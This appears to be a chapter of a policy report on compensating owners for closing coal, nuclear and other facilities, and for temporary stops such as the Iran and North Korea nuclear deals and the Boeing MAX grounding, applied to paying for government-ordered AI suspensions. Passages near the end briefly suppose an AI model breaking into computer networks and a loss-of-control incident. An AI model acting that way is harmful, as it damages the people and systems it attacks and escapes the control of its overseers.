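Germany negotiated a deal to pay two companies up to €4.35 billion for closing plants that burn lignite, a brown coal that pollutes more than hard coal. It made the owners of hard-coal plants bid against each other for compensation, and they got far less for the same capacity. The Netherlands gave most of its coal plant owners years of notice instead of money. In each case the owners knew much more than the government about how much they would lose.

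### A price for two companies

In January 2019 a commission appointed by the German government recommended ending coal power by 2038. An auction for lignite plants looked unworkable because RWE and LEAG controlled about 90% of the capacity. The companies also had to plan plant and mine closures together, because lignite isn't worth transporting far and each plant burns fuel from a nearby mine. The government instead negotiated with both companies, and a law of August 2020 promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG.

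EU law restricts payments that give a company an advantage over its competitors, so the European Commission had to approve the deal. The Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) sets out how Germany first justified the sums. Germany estimated the profits each plant would have earned without the law, then discounted them by 7.5% a year because money received later is worth less. At that rate, €100 due in ten years is worth about €49 today. Germany discounted the compensation in the same way.

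| | Compensation, discounted | Lost profits, discounted | How long plants would have to run for lost profits to exceed compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RWE | €1.337 billion | €1.525 billion | Until 2051 |
| LEAG | €0.565 billion | €1.291 billion | Until 2040 |

The Commission doubted these figures. Germany had assumed that some plants would run for 70 years, and its fuel and carbon price forecasts dated from 2018, before a sharp rise in the carbon price. More than half of RWE's lost profits came from four units that were going to stay open beyond 2030 anyway. Germany also claimed 14 years of lost profits for Niederaußem D, a unit from 1968, but couldn't confirm that it met pollution standards due to take effect in 2021.

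The cost of restoring the mines was just as hard to check. Germany's consultants worked from public information and acknowledged that the companies knew more. They estimated that early closure would add €15 million to €152 million to LEAG's mining and financing costs. LEAG claimed about €2 billion in damages on top of its lost profits. Its figure covers more kinds of cost, including payments to staff, but the published decision blacks out every item and shows only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap is exaggeration.

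### The same sum for a different reason

While the Commission was investigating, Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices rose sharply. The average German wholesale electricity price went from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038, and the government let two older ones run for another 15 months, but RWE's compensation stayed at €2.6 billion.

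Germany then submitted a new calculation, described in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). It covered only units closing by March 2025 and only profits up to the end of 2026, using the prices at which traders were already selling electricity for those years. Germany estimated that eight units would have earned €2.2 billion in discounted profits, compared with €1.7 billion for the compensation. Niederaußem D now had no lost profits. The Commission disregarded the profits claimed for 2026, but the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the compensation, and it approved the payment in December 2023.

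RWE's compensation stayed at €2.6 billion even though the reasons for paying it changed almost completely. It was first justified by lost profits up to 2051, and later by a few years of lost profits at very high prices. It looks as though the amount was negotiated first and the calculations were done afterwards. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) describes the money, to be paid in installments by 2030, as compensation for "significant financial burdens".

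The Commission concluded that German law would not have required the government to pay RWE any of the €2.6 billion. RWE would have fully written off 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed. The other two would still have had a book value of about €570 million, but RWE had more than seven years to prepare for losing them. RWE said it would have fought an order to close without compensation, and in return for the money it gave up its right to sue. At least part of the €2.6 billion was therefore a side payment for RWE's consent.

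### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Green Planet Energy, a German power supplier, told the Commission that the rising cost of carbon permits would have driven RWE to close its plants early, possibly before 2030. Two local energy companies claimed that compensation was keeping plants open. An owner that had to keep a plant open to be paid would have a reason to run it even at a loss.

Germany replied that the law set only the latest closing dates, and that an owner who closed sooner would still receive the full amount. Paying early closers in full is a good feature and largely answers the claim about delay. It does not prevent overpayment, because an owner who was going to close anyway is still paid.

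The Commission found the €2.6 billion payment to RWE proportionate partly because the war in Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, which made even RWE's oldest plants profitable. Neither RWE nor the government had foreseen this when the government agreed to the sum in 2020. If gas had stayed cheap while carbon permits became more expensive, the same payment might have replaced profits that RWE would never have made.

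ClientEarth, an environmental law group, raised a different objection. It argued that paying for the units in the new calculation could not make RWE close anything sooner, because RWE had already closed most of them. The Commission answered that RWE had closed them in the expectation of being paid. That is a reasonable answer, since a government that withheld the money at that point would find it hard to get an owner to close plants before being paid in future.

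Closing plants can also let other polluters emit more, just as retiring trawlers left more fish for the remaining boats. European power companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so closing a plant frees up permits that others could use. Germany promised to cancel permits to match the additional emissions cut by the closures.

### Paying LEAG as the facts come in

LEAG waited almost two years longer for approval and got different terms. Its plants will close between 2028 and 2038, too far ahead to know what they would have earned by staying open. European Newsroom reported that LEAG will get €1.2 billion for fixed costs regardless of when it stops burning coal, and up to €550 million more under certain conditions. Half of the €1.2 billion is for restoring mines and half for supporting employees, according to Table.Media's *EU Commission makes Leag compensation partly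 conditional* (2024).

The rest depends on the profits LEAG loses, which a formula will determine when the plants actually close, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Under the amended contract, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), the energy regulator sets this part each year from 2029 to 2042. LEAG must send in its figures by June 30, and the regulator can demand documents, question people and bring in outside experts.

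LEAG's capped formula is a better way to pay than RWE's fixed sum. The government won't have to rely on a forecast from 2020, and it will owe LEAG less if lignite is unprofitable by 2035. LEAG will still know its business better than the regulator does, but the formula and the cap limit how far it can exaggerate.

### Auctions with a falling ceiling

Germany had enough hard-coal plants to make their owners compete for closure payments. Each owner named a price per megawatt of capacity for giving up coal, and winners received the price they had named. When there were too many bids, the regulator divided each price by the plant's past carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and accepted the bids with the lowest results first. The trawler auction worked in much the same way, but used the catch instead of emissions.

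In Germany's first coal closure auction, bids could not exceed €165,000 per megawatt. The regulator accepted bids for 4,788 megawatts at an average of €66,259 per megawatt, or about €317 million in total, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). It announced the winners on December 1, 2020, and they had to stop selling coal power a month later.

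The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and was the most efficient in the auction. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* gives its capacity as 1,600 megawatts. Since no winning bid exceeded €150,000 per megawatt, Vattenfall got at most €240 million for a plant that had cost around €3 billion to build. Vattenfall evidently didn't expect to earn much from running the plant, so a negotiator who started from the construction cost could have paid many times more than necessary.

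Owners who waited faced a lower ceiling. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) puts it at €155,000 per megawatt in the second round, and the law reduced it further in later years. If the ceiling falls by €10,000 per megawatt in a year, waiting that year costs the owner of a 500-megawatt plant €5 million, assuming the plant could win at the ceiling either time. The owner is better off closing now if the plant would earn €3 million in the extra year, but better off waiting if it would earn €8 million, so the least profitable plants tend to close first.

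| Round | Megawatts wanted | Megawatts bought | Winning bids per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| Third (2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | €0 to €155,000 |
| Seventh and last (2023) | 542 | about 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

The ceiling did little to control prices when too few owners took part. In the third round every bidder won, including those who asked for the maximum. The average price rose to €102,799 per megawatt, 55% more than in the first round, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). At least one owner bid €0, presumably because it wanted to stop burning coal anyway.

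Owners also had reason to bid because the regulator could close plants without compensation if an auction drew too few bids. After the last round, it banned the utility EnBW from burning coal at Heilbronn 7, a plant of nearly 780 megawatts, with 30 months' notice and no compensation. At that round's winning prices, the owner of a plant this size would have received between €35 million and €66 million. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) lists 41 paid closures over the seven rounds and three unpaid ones. From 2027, the regulator will order all further closures without compensation.

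Germany originally offered the lignite companies RWE and LEAG an average of €483,000 per megawatt, about seven times the average price in the first hard-coal auction. Some of that difference is justified, because lignite plants had cheaper fuel and closing them early disrupted the mines. But the two companies also faced no competitor that could offer to close for less.

### Years of notice in the Netherlands

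Critics of the German payments pointed to the Netherlands, which passed a law in 2019 banning power stations from burning coal. Three modern plants could burn coal until the end of 2029 and an older one until the end of 2024, and none of their owners received compensation for the ban. (The government later paid owners separately for a temporary limit on how much coal they burned.) A fifth plant, Vattenfall's Hemweg 8 in Amsterdam, had to close almost immediately, and Vattenfall received €52.5 million. This was around €80,000 per megawatt, within the range paid in the German auctions.

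RWE and Uniper, which had opened their Dutch coal plants only a few years before the law, sued for compensation. In November 2022 a court in The Hague rejected their claims. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property but found that they could have foreseen stricter climate rules when they invested. The law also gave them a long transition period and let them keep running the plants on other fuels, such as wood.

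Ten years' notice can spare an owner about two-thirds of the loss from closure at no cost to taxpayers, but the plant pollutes for another ten years. Suppose a plant would earn profits of €100 million a year for 20 more years. At Germany's discount rate of 7.5%, those profits are worth about €1.02 billion today. If the government closes the plant at once, the owner loses all of it. If it gives ten years' notice, the owner keeps the first ten years of profits, worth €686 million today, and loses the remaining €333 million.

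### A nuclear promise that lasted a few months

Germany's nuclear owners had a stronger claim than its coal owners because the state had made them a specific promise. A 2002 law allowed each nuclear plant to produce a fixed amount of additional electricity before closing. In late 2010 a new government increased those amounts, extending the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima disaster that March, parliament canceled the extension and set closing dates up to the end of 2022.

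Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the nuclear exit in December 2016. It found that the state had regulated the plants without seizing them and did not have to pay for canceling the 12-year extension. But the court found two gaps in the law. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate all the electricity they had been promised in 2002, and owners got nothing for investments that they had made during the few months when the extension was official policy and that had since become worthless.

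Suppose an owner spent €50 million on new equipment in January 2011 because its plant now had 12 more years to run. Under the ruling, it could ask for whatever part of that money the reversal had wasted, but not for 12 years of profits. A government that quickly reverses a policy therefore has to compensate people for the money they wasted by relying on it, which is usually much less than the profits they expected.

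The owners and the government settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, and EnBW and E.ON the remainder. Nearly all the money was for the electricity promised in 2002, and the rest was for wasted investments.

Coal owners tried to use the nuclear ruling as a precedent, but the Commission rejected the comparison because no law had ever guaranteed lignite plants a certain amount of production. In its view, any expectation that the plants could run indefinitely had been weak since 2010, when the government began planning a smaller role for fossil fuels.

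### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Some foreign owners could also seek compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which let a company that had invested in another member country's energy industry take that country to international arbitration. German companies couldn't use the treaty against Germany, but Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, could. In 2012 it claimed more than €4 billion over the nuclear exit. It dropped the case as part of the 2021 settlement, so the arbitrators never decided what Germany owed.

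In 2021 RWE and Uniper brought arbitration claims against the Netherlands over its coal ban, under the Energy Charter Treaty. RWE asked for about €1.4 billion and Uniper for up to €1 billion. Uniper agreed to withdraw its claim when the German government rescued it from bankruptcy during the energy crisis. In July 2023 Germany's highest civil court ruled that EU companies can't bring this kind of arbitration against EU countries. RWE dropped its claim soon afterwards, so neither company won any compensation through arbitration.

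The treaty still had some effect. LEAG's owners told the Commission that they would have been entitled to compensation under it if Germany hadn't paid, and avoiding such claims was one of the benefits Germany got from its contracts. Germany secured this benefit in the 2025 contract, which takes effect only once LEAG's parent companies, and the people behind them, have signed away their right to sue.

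### Money for workers and regions

A separate German law of 2020 promised coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038, about nine times what the coal companies RWE and LEAG can receive. The affected states can spend up to €14 billion of this on local projects, and the federal government can spend up to €26 billion on things like railways and research institutes. Payments to plant operators are additional, although Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender* describes them as part of the €40 billion.

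Workers who lose their jobs at 58 or later can receive a monthly allowance directly for up to five years until they draw a pension. LEAG's €600 million for employees goes through the company and covers the gap between their current pay and what they will get from a pension or another job.

The regional money could slowly help a town whose mine has closed. A 55-year-old miner may retire before a railway approved in 2020 opens, and the jobs it creates may go to people who never worked in coal. These problems matter less in a region that has until 2038 to adapt. But a railway or research institute would not help people sent home during a sudden AI halt.

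### Choosing a method for AI

The number of owners would largely determine which method a government could use. Thousands of companies own AI chips, so they could compete in an auction for payments to switch the chips off. Only a handful of companies run the most advanced models, and a government that needed all of them to stop would have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with RWE and LEAG. Each company would then have a strong incentive to overstate its losses.

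A contract like LEAG's could partly solve this problem. The government could immediately pay costs that officials can verify, such as computing contracts that the provider can't cancel, and calculate compensation for lost profits later from the provider's accounts. It could also require the provider and its parent companies to give up their right to sue before receiving any money. Anthropic's loss could be between $61 million and $184 million a day by the estimates given earlier, so settling later could save the government billions of dollars over a few months.

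Models that are about to be retired raise the same problem as old coal plants. Suppose Alder plans to retire a model in one month, and the government then halts it for three. Alder loses only one month of sales, so compensating it for three months would pay it three times what it lost. Officials could check the retirement date, because providers often announce one to customers months ahead. But if a model must still be in service when the halt begins to qualify for payment, providers will put off retiring old ones. Germany avoided this problem by paying owners of lignite plants the same sum however early they closed them.

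Whether a provider deserves payment should depend on how much more it would have earned with the model running, rather than on whether it was losing money overall. Anthropic had an operating loss last summer, but a halt would still have cost it money.

In a planned suspension, advance notice could replace some of the compensation. With two weeks' notice, the translation agency could connect and test an older model before losing the newer one, preventing most of its $45,000 loss. A hospital could hire temporary staff and practice working on paper. Providers would gain less from a short warning, but they could stop renting extra computing power and avoid selling subscriptions they couldn't honor.

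A coal plant does roughly the same damage every year, so a government can decide how many more years of it to accept. An AI model that is breaking into computer networks could do most of its damage during the notice period, and announcing the shutdown date might prompt people to misuse the model while they still can. The closest precedent for such an emergency is the Hemweg 8 coal plant, which had to shut almost at once. Its owner received cash because the owner had no time to prepare.

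## What has been paid for stops meant to be temporary?

A government that permanently closes a coal plant can settle with its owner once. For a temporary closure, the two sides must also agree on what happens if it drags on and what each may do if the other is late. Governments and companies have paid for temporary stops with fuel oil, the recipient's own frozen money, aircraft discounts and electricity bill credits. A 2013 deal with Iran, which paid in small installments while inspectors watched, went most smoothly. A 1994 deal with North Korea kept the country's plutonium plants shut for eight years, but it collapsed after both sides fell behind on their promises.

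### Why a pause has a different price

Suppose a machine earns its owner $10 million a month. A government that wants to scrap it has to agree with the owner on the value of everything it would still have earned. The government should pay much less if it only wants the machine off until a danger has passed, because the owner keeps the machine.

But nobody knows how long the danger will last. If stops of two, four and twelve months are equally likely, the average loss is $60 million. An owner who accepts $60 million in advance gains $40 million if the stop lasts two months and loses $60 million if it lasts twelve. Once the government has paid, it saves no money by ending the stop early.

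Monthly payments solve both problems if the rate follows the owner's loss, which often changes from month to month. Customers may wait for a few weeks and then sign with a competitor, so a flat rate pays too much at first and too little later. Once the rate is too low, the owner will want to restart, though the government may still need the machine off.

An owner who can restart a machine also has bargaining power that the owner of a demolished plant lacks. Each time a payment is due, the owner can threaten to switch the machine back on, and the payer can threaten to withhold the money. States A and B needed this kind of mutual threat to keep their deal in force. How well the threats work depends on how quickly each side can notice a breach and respond.

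### Oil for North Korea's reactors

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading used fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon, possibly to extract plutonium for weapons. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. North Korea would freeze the reactor, two larger ones it was still building and its plutonium plant, and would eventually dismantle them all. The United States would arrange for two modern reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, with the first due by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver the reactors and the oil.

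The oil was supposed to replace the energy North Korea gave up. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, 500,000 tonnes was what one North Korean power station would burn in a year at full capacity. An ordinary power station can generate about 2 million megawatt-hours from that much oil, roughly what a 220-megawatt plant produces in a year of running nonstop. North Korea's only working reactor was rated at 5 megawatts. Almost all of the oil was therefore for reactors that didn't work yet, which the cut-off date in the Montreal Protocol's fund would have excluded. This was far too generous as compensation, but it made more sense as a side payment, because the unfinished reactors could have produced much more plutonium than the working one.

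South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for nearly all of the reactors, at an estimated $4.6 billion, and the United States took the lead on funding the oil. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the American share to be $20 million to $30 million a year. He counted on other countries to pay the rest, but they gave much less than he hoped. Wit (1999), an American official who worked on the deal, explains in *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* that many governments saw the reactors as a South Korean commercial project and KEDO as an American creation.

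KEDO had also promised a set quantity of oil, so its donors bore the risk of a price rise. KEDO paid about $97 a tonne, including shipping, in the 1998 delivery year. In 2001 it paid $90.86 million for 559,613 tonnes, or about $162 a tonne (KEDO 2002).

### Late oil and later reactors

KEDO delivered a full year's oil on time only once between 1996 and 1998. By July 1998, with three months left in the delivery year, it had sent 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes due and was too deep in debt to buy much more. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the chairman put the debt at $47 million, though a State Department official said it had fallen to $38 million. North Korea responded to the delays by starting maintenance work at its plutonium plant and warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences.

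The warning may have worked. American contributions to KEDO doubled from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998, then rose to $65.1 million in 1999, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin, 2005). Oil shipments became more regular and the plutonium plant stayed shut. Congress had other reasons to be alarmed about North Korea, including the rocket it fired over Japan in August 1998, so the warning doesn't fully explain the increase.

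Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at the frozen sites throughout. Checking where the oil went was harder. North Korea had promised to use it only for heat and electricity, and KEDO installed meters at the power stations. Power cuts kept disrupting the meters, and nobody measured the oil in storage or in transit. American officials thought North Korea might have misused about 5% of the oil. That was a minor problem, since the deal was meant to keep the plutonium plants shut down.

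The reactors fell much further behind. Workers didn't begin digging the foundations until September 2001. North Korea caused some of the delay when it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in April 2000 in a dispute over their contract. KEDO's contractor then brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan. By then the first reactor could not have been running before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

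The contract partly protected the donors by letting KEDO withhold the key nuclear parts until the IAEA had examined North Korea's nuclear history and accounted for all its material. But KEDO had to clear the site, dredge a harbor and start manufacturing before then, and by the end of 2001 it had spent over $745 million of borrowed money.

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over a secret program to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped oil deliveries starting in December. Within weeks North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor, expelled the inspectors and said it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could restart that fast because it had never dismantled anything. It was also in little danger of running out of oil if its tanks were as full as a year earlier, when they held nearly eight months' supply. Manyin reports that China's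 fuel exports to North Korea then nearly doubled in two years, which would have further reduced the effect of the cutoff.

KEDO formally ended the reactor project in May 2006, when the reactors were 34.5% complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October. Once the reactors were finished, North Korea was supposed to repay their cost over 20 years, so South Korea had financed its share as a loan. According to Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*, South Korea has recovered none of the 1.37 trillion won it lent, and by September 2024 it had spent another 1.88 trillion won on interest. KEDO still sends North Korea a claim for damages every year. North Korea has replied only once, in 2011, when it called the claim an "unfair act".

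Critics say the aid propped up North Korea's government and taught it to make threats for money. Supporters point out that the country made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The oil cost roughly $500 million over that period, or about $60 million a year, which looks cheap for that result. The reactors are harder to defend because the donors could stop sending oil within a month, but they couldn't recover the harbor and excavation work already completed in North Korea.

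### Iran's own money, released by the month

On November 24, 2013, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program for six months while they negotiated a lasting deal. Iran had to dilute half of its uranium enriched to nearly 20% within three months and, according to The Iran Primer's *White House*, convert the rest to a less usable form within six. Enriching uranium to nearly 20% is most of the work of making weapons-grade material. Iran also accepted a cap on its stock of less enriched uranium.

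In return, Iran got $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had kept in foreign banks. Until then, Iran could spend that money only on humanitarian goods or on trade with the country holding it. The United States also paused its efforts to further reduce Iran's oil exports, according to guidance for companies from OFAC, its sanctions office. Most other sanctions stayed in place.

Iran received the money in eight installments of $450 million to $550 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House*. For some installments, Iran first had to finish specific work, such as diluting the uranium, the Arms Control Association reports. The IAEA alone decided whether Iran had done what it promised. Its inspectors had daily access to the main sites, and it reported monthly.

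If Iran had broken the deal after four installments, it would have kept about $2.1 billion and lost the same amount in later installments. The six powers would have lost little more than the latest installment, and the U.S. Treasury Department stressed that it could also bring back the suspended sanctions. The eighth installment fell on July 20, 2014, the day the deal was due to end, so Iran had a reason to comply until the last day.

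By then the negotiators had a draft but still disagreed on major points, so they extended the deal to November 24 and later by another seven months. According to an Iranian news report, *Iran to receive remaining $4.2 billion of blocked funds*, the first extension released $2.8 billion and the second was to release $4.2 billion.

| Period | Money released | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
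| First six months | $4.2 billion | $700 million |
| Extension of about four months | $2.8 billion | $700 million |
| Extension of seven months | $4.2 billion, in six payments | $600 million |

The price of more time therefore barely changed. If it had risen with each extension, Iran would have gained by dragging out the talks. The extensions also added new commitments on both sides, so the money was only part of the exchange.

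The arrangement used no taxpayer money from the six countries, which must have made it easier to accept than paying a rival directly. But it reduced their leverage, because a government can't threaten to withhold money it has already released. A state that already restricts another's access to advanced chips could compensate it for an AI suspension in much the same way, by approving a batch of exports each month.

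In November 2014 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said both sides had kept their commitments, and in July 2015 they reached the longer, final deal. The $700 million a month does not by itself explain why Iran complied, because Iran also wanted the much larger sanctions relief that a final deal would bring, and it could lose that by cheating. The United States abandoned the final deal in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year.

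### Boeing's payments to airlines

In March 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a new passenger jet, after two crashes killed 346 people. The American regulator let it fly again in November 2020. During those twenty months airlines canceled flights, leased other aircraft and waited for jets they had ordered. Boeing compensated the airlines, but the authorities that grounded the aircraft did not.

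In July 2019, when Boeing hoped the jets would be flying again by the end of the year, it set aside $5.6 billion to compensate its customers. By January 2020, with the jets still grounded, the total had grown to $8.3 billion. Boeing negotiated with each airline separately and kept most of the terms secret. It paid some of the compensation in cash and provided the rest as discounts, services and other help over several years. Turkish Airlines reportedly settled for $225 million, a third of it in forms such as spare parts and training.

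Compensating airlines in kind helped Boeing keep them as customers, since a discount on the next aircraft is worthless to an airline that switches to Airbus. An AI provider could similarly offer free use after a suspension. That would help a translation agency with a backlog, but not one that had run out of money during the suspension.

Boeing's customers got far better compensation than Anthropic's standard terms would allow. Their bargaining power probably explains much of the difference. A large airline orders billions of dollars' worth of aircraft under a contract its own lawyers have negotiated, and Boeing needs its next order. AI customers who spend $10 million a year could perhaps ask for similar terms, but the thousands who sign up online can't.

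Workers and passengers, who were not parties to the airlines' contracts with Boeing, mostly had to look after themselves. Southwest, the American airline with the most MAX jets, estimated that the grounding cost it $828 million in 2019. Its pilots' union sued Boeing that October, claiming more than $100 million in lost pay. In December Southwest reached a partial settlement with Boeing and said it would share about $125 million from it with employees. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the jet's fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020 after Boeing stopped production. Passengers on canceled flights could usually get a refund or another flight, but no compensation for events they missed.

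Boeing is the closest of these cases to Alder, the invented company whose dangerous model caused a halt. Boeing could afford to pay because it sold other aircraft and weapons, and because it could borrow billions of dollars during the pandemic. An AI provider whose only product was suspended would have to compensate its customers while paying for computing power it couldn't use.

### Electricity users who agree to be switched off

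Power grids have to match supply and demand every second. When a power station fails or a heat wave raises demand, it can be cheaper to pay a factory to stop than to keep a spare power station ready all year. The factory signs up in advance and usually gets an availability payment for being ready to stop, whether or not anyone asks it to, and an activation payment for each time it stops.

Until 2022, Germany held weekly auctions for contracts that let the grid operator switch off large industrial users. A user could get at most €500 a week for each megawatt it offered, plus up to €400 for each megawatt-hour it gave up. An aluminum smelter that offered 100 megawatts at those prices would receive €50,000 a week, or €2.6 million a year, for being ready to switch off. If the grid operator switched it off for five hours, the smelter would earn another €200,000.

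The availability payment gives the smelter a reason to prepare before it is asked to stop. The smelter has to install switches and plan its production so that it can stop safely, and it won't do that for after-the-event compensation it may never receive. The grid operator gets a known price and a user who has already agreed to stop. Checking is easy because a meter shows whether the user stopped. A user who doesn't stop can lose the payment and eventually the contract.

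In August 2023 Riot Platforms, a computing company that runs a huge bitcoin mine in Texas, reported $31.7 million in credits for cutting its electricity use. That was more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoin it mined that month, which were worth roughly $9 million.

Only $7.4 million of the credits came from programs that pay users to be ready to stop. The other $24.2 million came from selling electricity. Riot had bought power years ahead at a fixed price and could sell it back when the market price jumped. If it had 400 megawatts at $40 a megawatt-hour and the market price hit $3,000, selling the power for an hour would bring in $1.2 million, while mining with it might earn $40,000. At that price, Riot would have a financial reason to stop mining without being ordered to.

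Critics objected that Texans, who were being asked by their grid operator to save electricity during the same heat wave, would help pay for those credits through their bills. They also pointed out that the mine was being rewarded for reducing demand it had itself added. Riot answered that a mine can shut down within minutes and so makes the grid more reliable. Both sides have a fair point. Riot's resale profit was what any buyer with a good long-term contract would have made. The readiness payments are more open to the criticism about added demand, because they give companies a reason to build something just to offer to turn it off. The same worry arose with fishing fleets.

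Bitcoin mining is also unusually easy to interrupt. The company loses the coins it would have mined during the interruption, but no customer is waiting for an answer. An AI data center could probably pause a training run on similar terms. If it paused a model that hospitals were using, the data center would receive the activation payment, but the hospitals would bear most of the loss.

### A limit the Dutch government needed to undo

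From January 2022 the Netherlands limited its coal plants to about a third of their annual capacity. The limit was meant to last three years and help the country meet a climate target that its courts had enforced. It was in addition to the permanent ban on burning coal from 2030. The owners were entitled to compensation for what the limit cost them.

That June, with Russia cutting gas supplies to Europe, the government lifted the limit so that coal could replace some of the gas. It still owed the owners compensation for the months when the limit had applied, but not for the two and a half years that had remained.

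The losses from those months are hard to estimate because they depend on how much plants earned per megawatt-hour and when their owners chose to run them. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt plant that ran at 35% of capacity instead of its normal 80% would have lost about 1.8 million megawatt-hours between January 1 and June 20, when the government lifted the limit. If it usually made €20 on each, it lost €37 million. If the energy crisis had raised that to €80, it lost €147 million. But an owner could also have used most of its yearly allowance in the first half of the year, planning to stand idle later, and lost very little because the government lifted the limit before the idle months came.

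The government could change its mind only because the plants were still standing and staffed. It could not have called on Hemweg 8, which it had paid to close in 2019. A state that suspends an AI system may also need it back, for example to defend computer networks in a crisis. Paying owners to keep their equipment and staff ready therefore benefits the state as well as the owners.

### When one side falls behind

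| Stop | Who paid | What the payment depended on | What happened when things slipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | The United States, South Korea, Japan, the EU and others | Inspectors confirming that known sites were off | Late oil brought threats to restart, and a secret program ended the deal |
| Iran | Nobody's taxpayers, since the money was Iran's | Monthly inspection reports, with some payments tied to finished steps | Talks overran twice, and the two sides extended at a similar monthly rate |
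| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Losses negotiated with each airline | The grounding lasted longer than planned, and the bill grew |
| Interruptible power | Electricity users, through their bills | Meter readings | The user loses payment and may lose the contract |
| Dutch coal limit | The Dutch state | Earnings lost under the limit | The government ended the limit early |

Verification mattered most in the two nuclear deals, because the states being paid had a strong reason to cheat. It worked well at the sites inspectors could visit, but it didn't cover a program that North Korea had hidden elsewhere. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a state could run its models in a secret data center.

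The side that pays can also break a deal. North Korea kept its known plants shut down through several years of late oil deliveries, and it had a legitimate complaint when it began working on the plutonium plant in 1998. KEDO couldn't promise delivery dates because each shipment depended on money that several parliaments had yet to approve. Its only reserve was $19 million from Japan, which it could use to back loans but not to buy oil. A full year's oil cost about $49 million at the time. If the donors had deposited that much at the start, KEDO could have delivered on schedule and asked the parliaments to refill the account afterwards.

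## How would a payment scheme for AI suspensions work?

Lawmakers have only begun to write rules for stopping AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers when it may restart. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large provider to shut down a system after a serious incident. The bill includes fines for disobeying an order but no compensation.

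The bill would allow orders only against a provider whose own system was involved in an incident, such as a loss of control or an accident that killed ten people. Most providers that received an order would therefore have a weak claim to compensation, like Alder, but their customers would still lose money.

### Funds for harm caused by AI

The closest existing designs are for funds that would compensate people harmed by AI. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers what such a fund could borrow from vaccines and nuclear power. During the Covid pandemic, international schemes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. People in countries with weak courts could get money, and manufacturers could ship vaccines quickly with less fear of lawsuits.

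A nuclear accident can cost more than any one company or insurer can pay. The Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear liability, therefore provides three layers of cover: at least €700 million of private insurance, at least €500 million of national cover and at least €300 million backed by several states together. Victims claim through the plant's operator, regardless of who was at fault.

*Acting with AI* (2026) reviews similar ideas for AI, including compulsory insurance and guarantee funds. All these designs cover harm done by an AI system, not losses from switching one off. Tran looks only at harm to outsiders, "distinct from losses borne by AI developers or system owners and deployers", and so excludes most of the people who would lose from a suspension.

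Losses from a suspension are in one respect easier to compensate than harm caused by AI, because everyone knows which order switched a service off and when. Someone harmed by AI may struggle to show which system was responsible. The harder part is that everyone may claim at once, which worries insurers.

### Which halts would qualify?

The simplest rule is to pay only when a government orders a halt, but governments also make requests. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, complying under protest, and Perez notes that the request relied on voluntary agreements. Paying only for orders would give providers a reason to refuse every request until an order arrived, which could waste days in an emergency. But if requests counted too, a provider with a failing product might persuade a friendly official to make one. The scheme could make this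 harder by requiring officials to put requests in writing and publish their reasons.

Courts might also order halts. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California to stop them from training and deploying next-generation models until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. If a court found that a provider had broken the law, paying that provider would be hard to defend. But a hospital that used the model would have done nothing wrong, and it would lose the same amount whoever ordered the halt.

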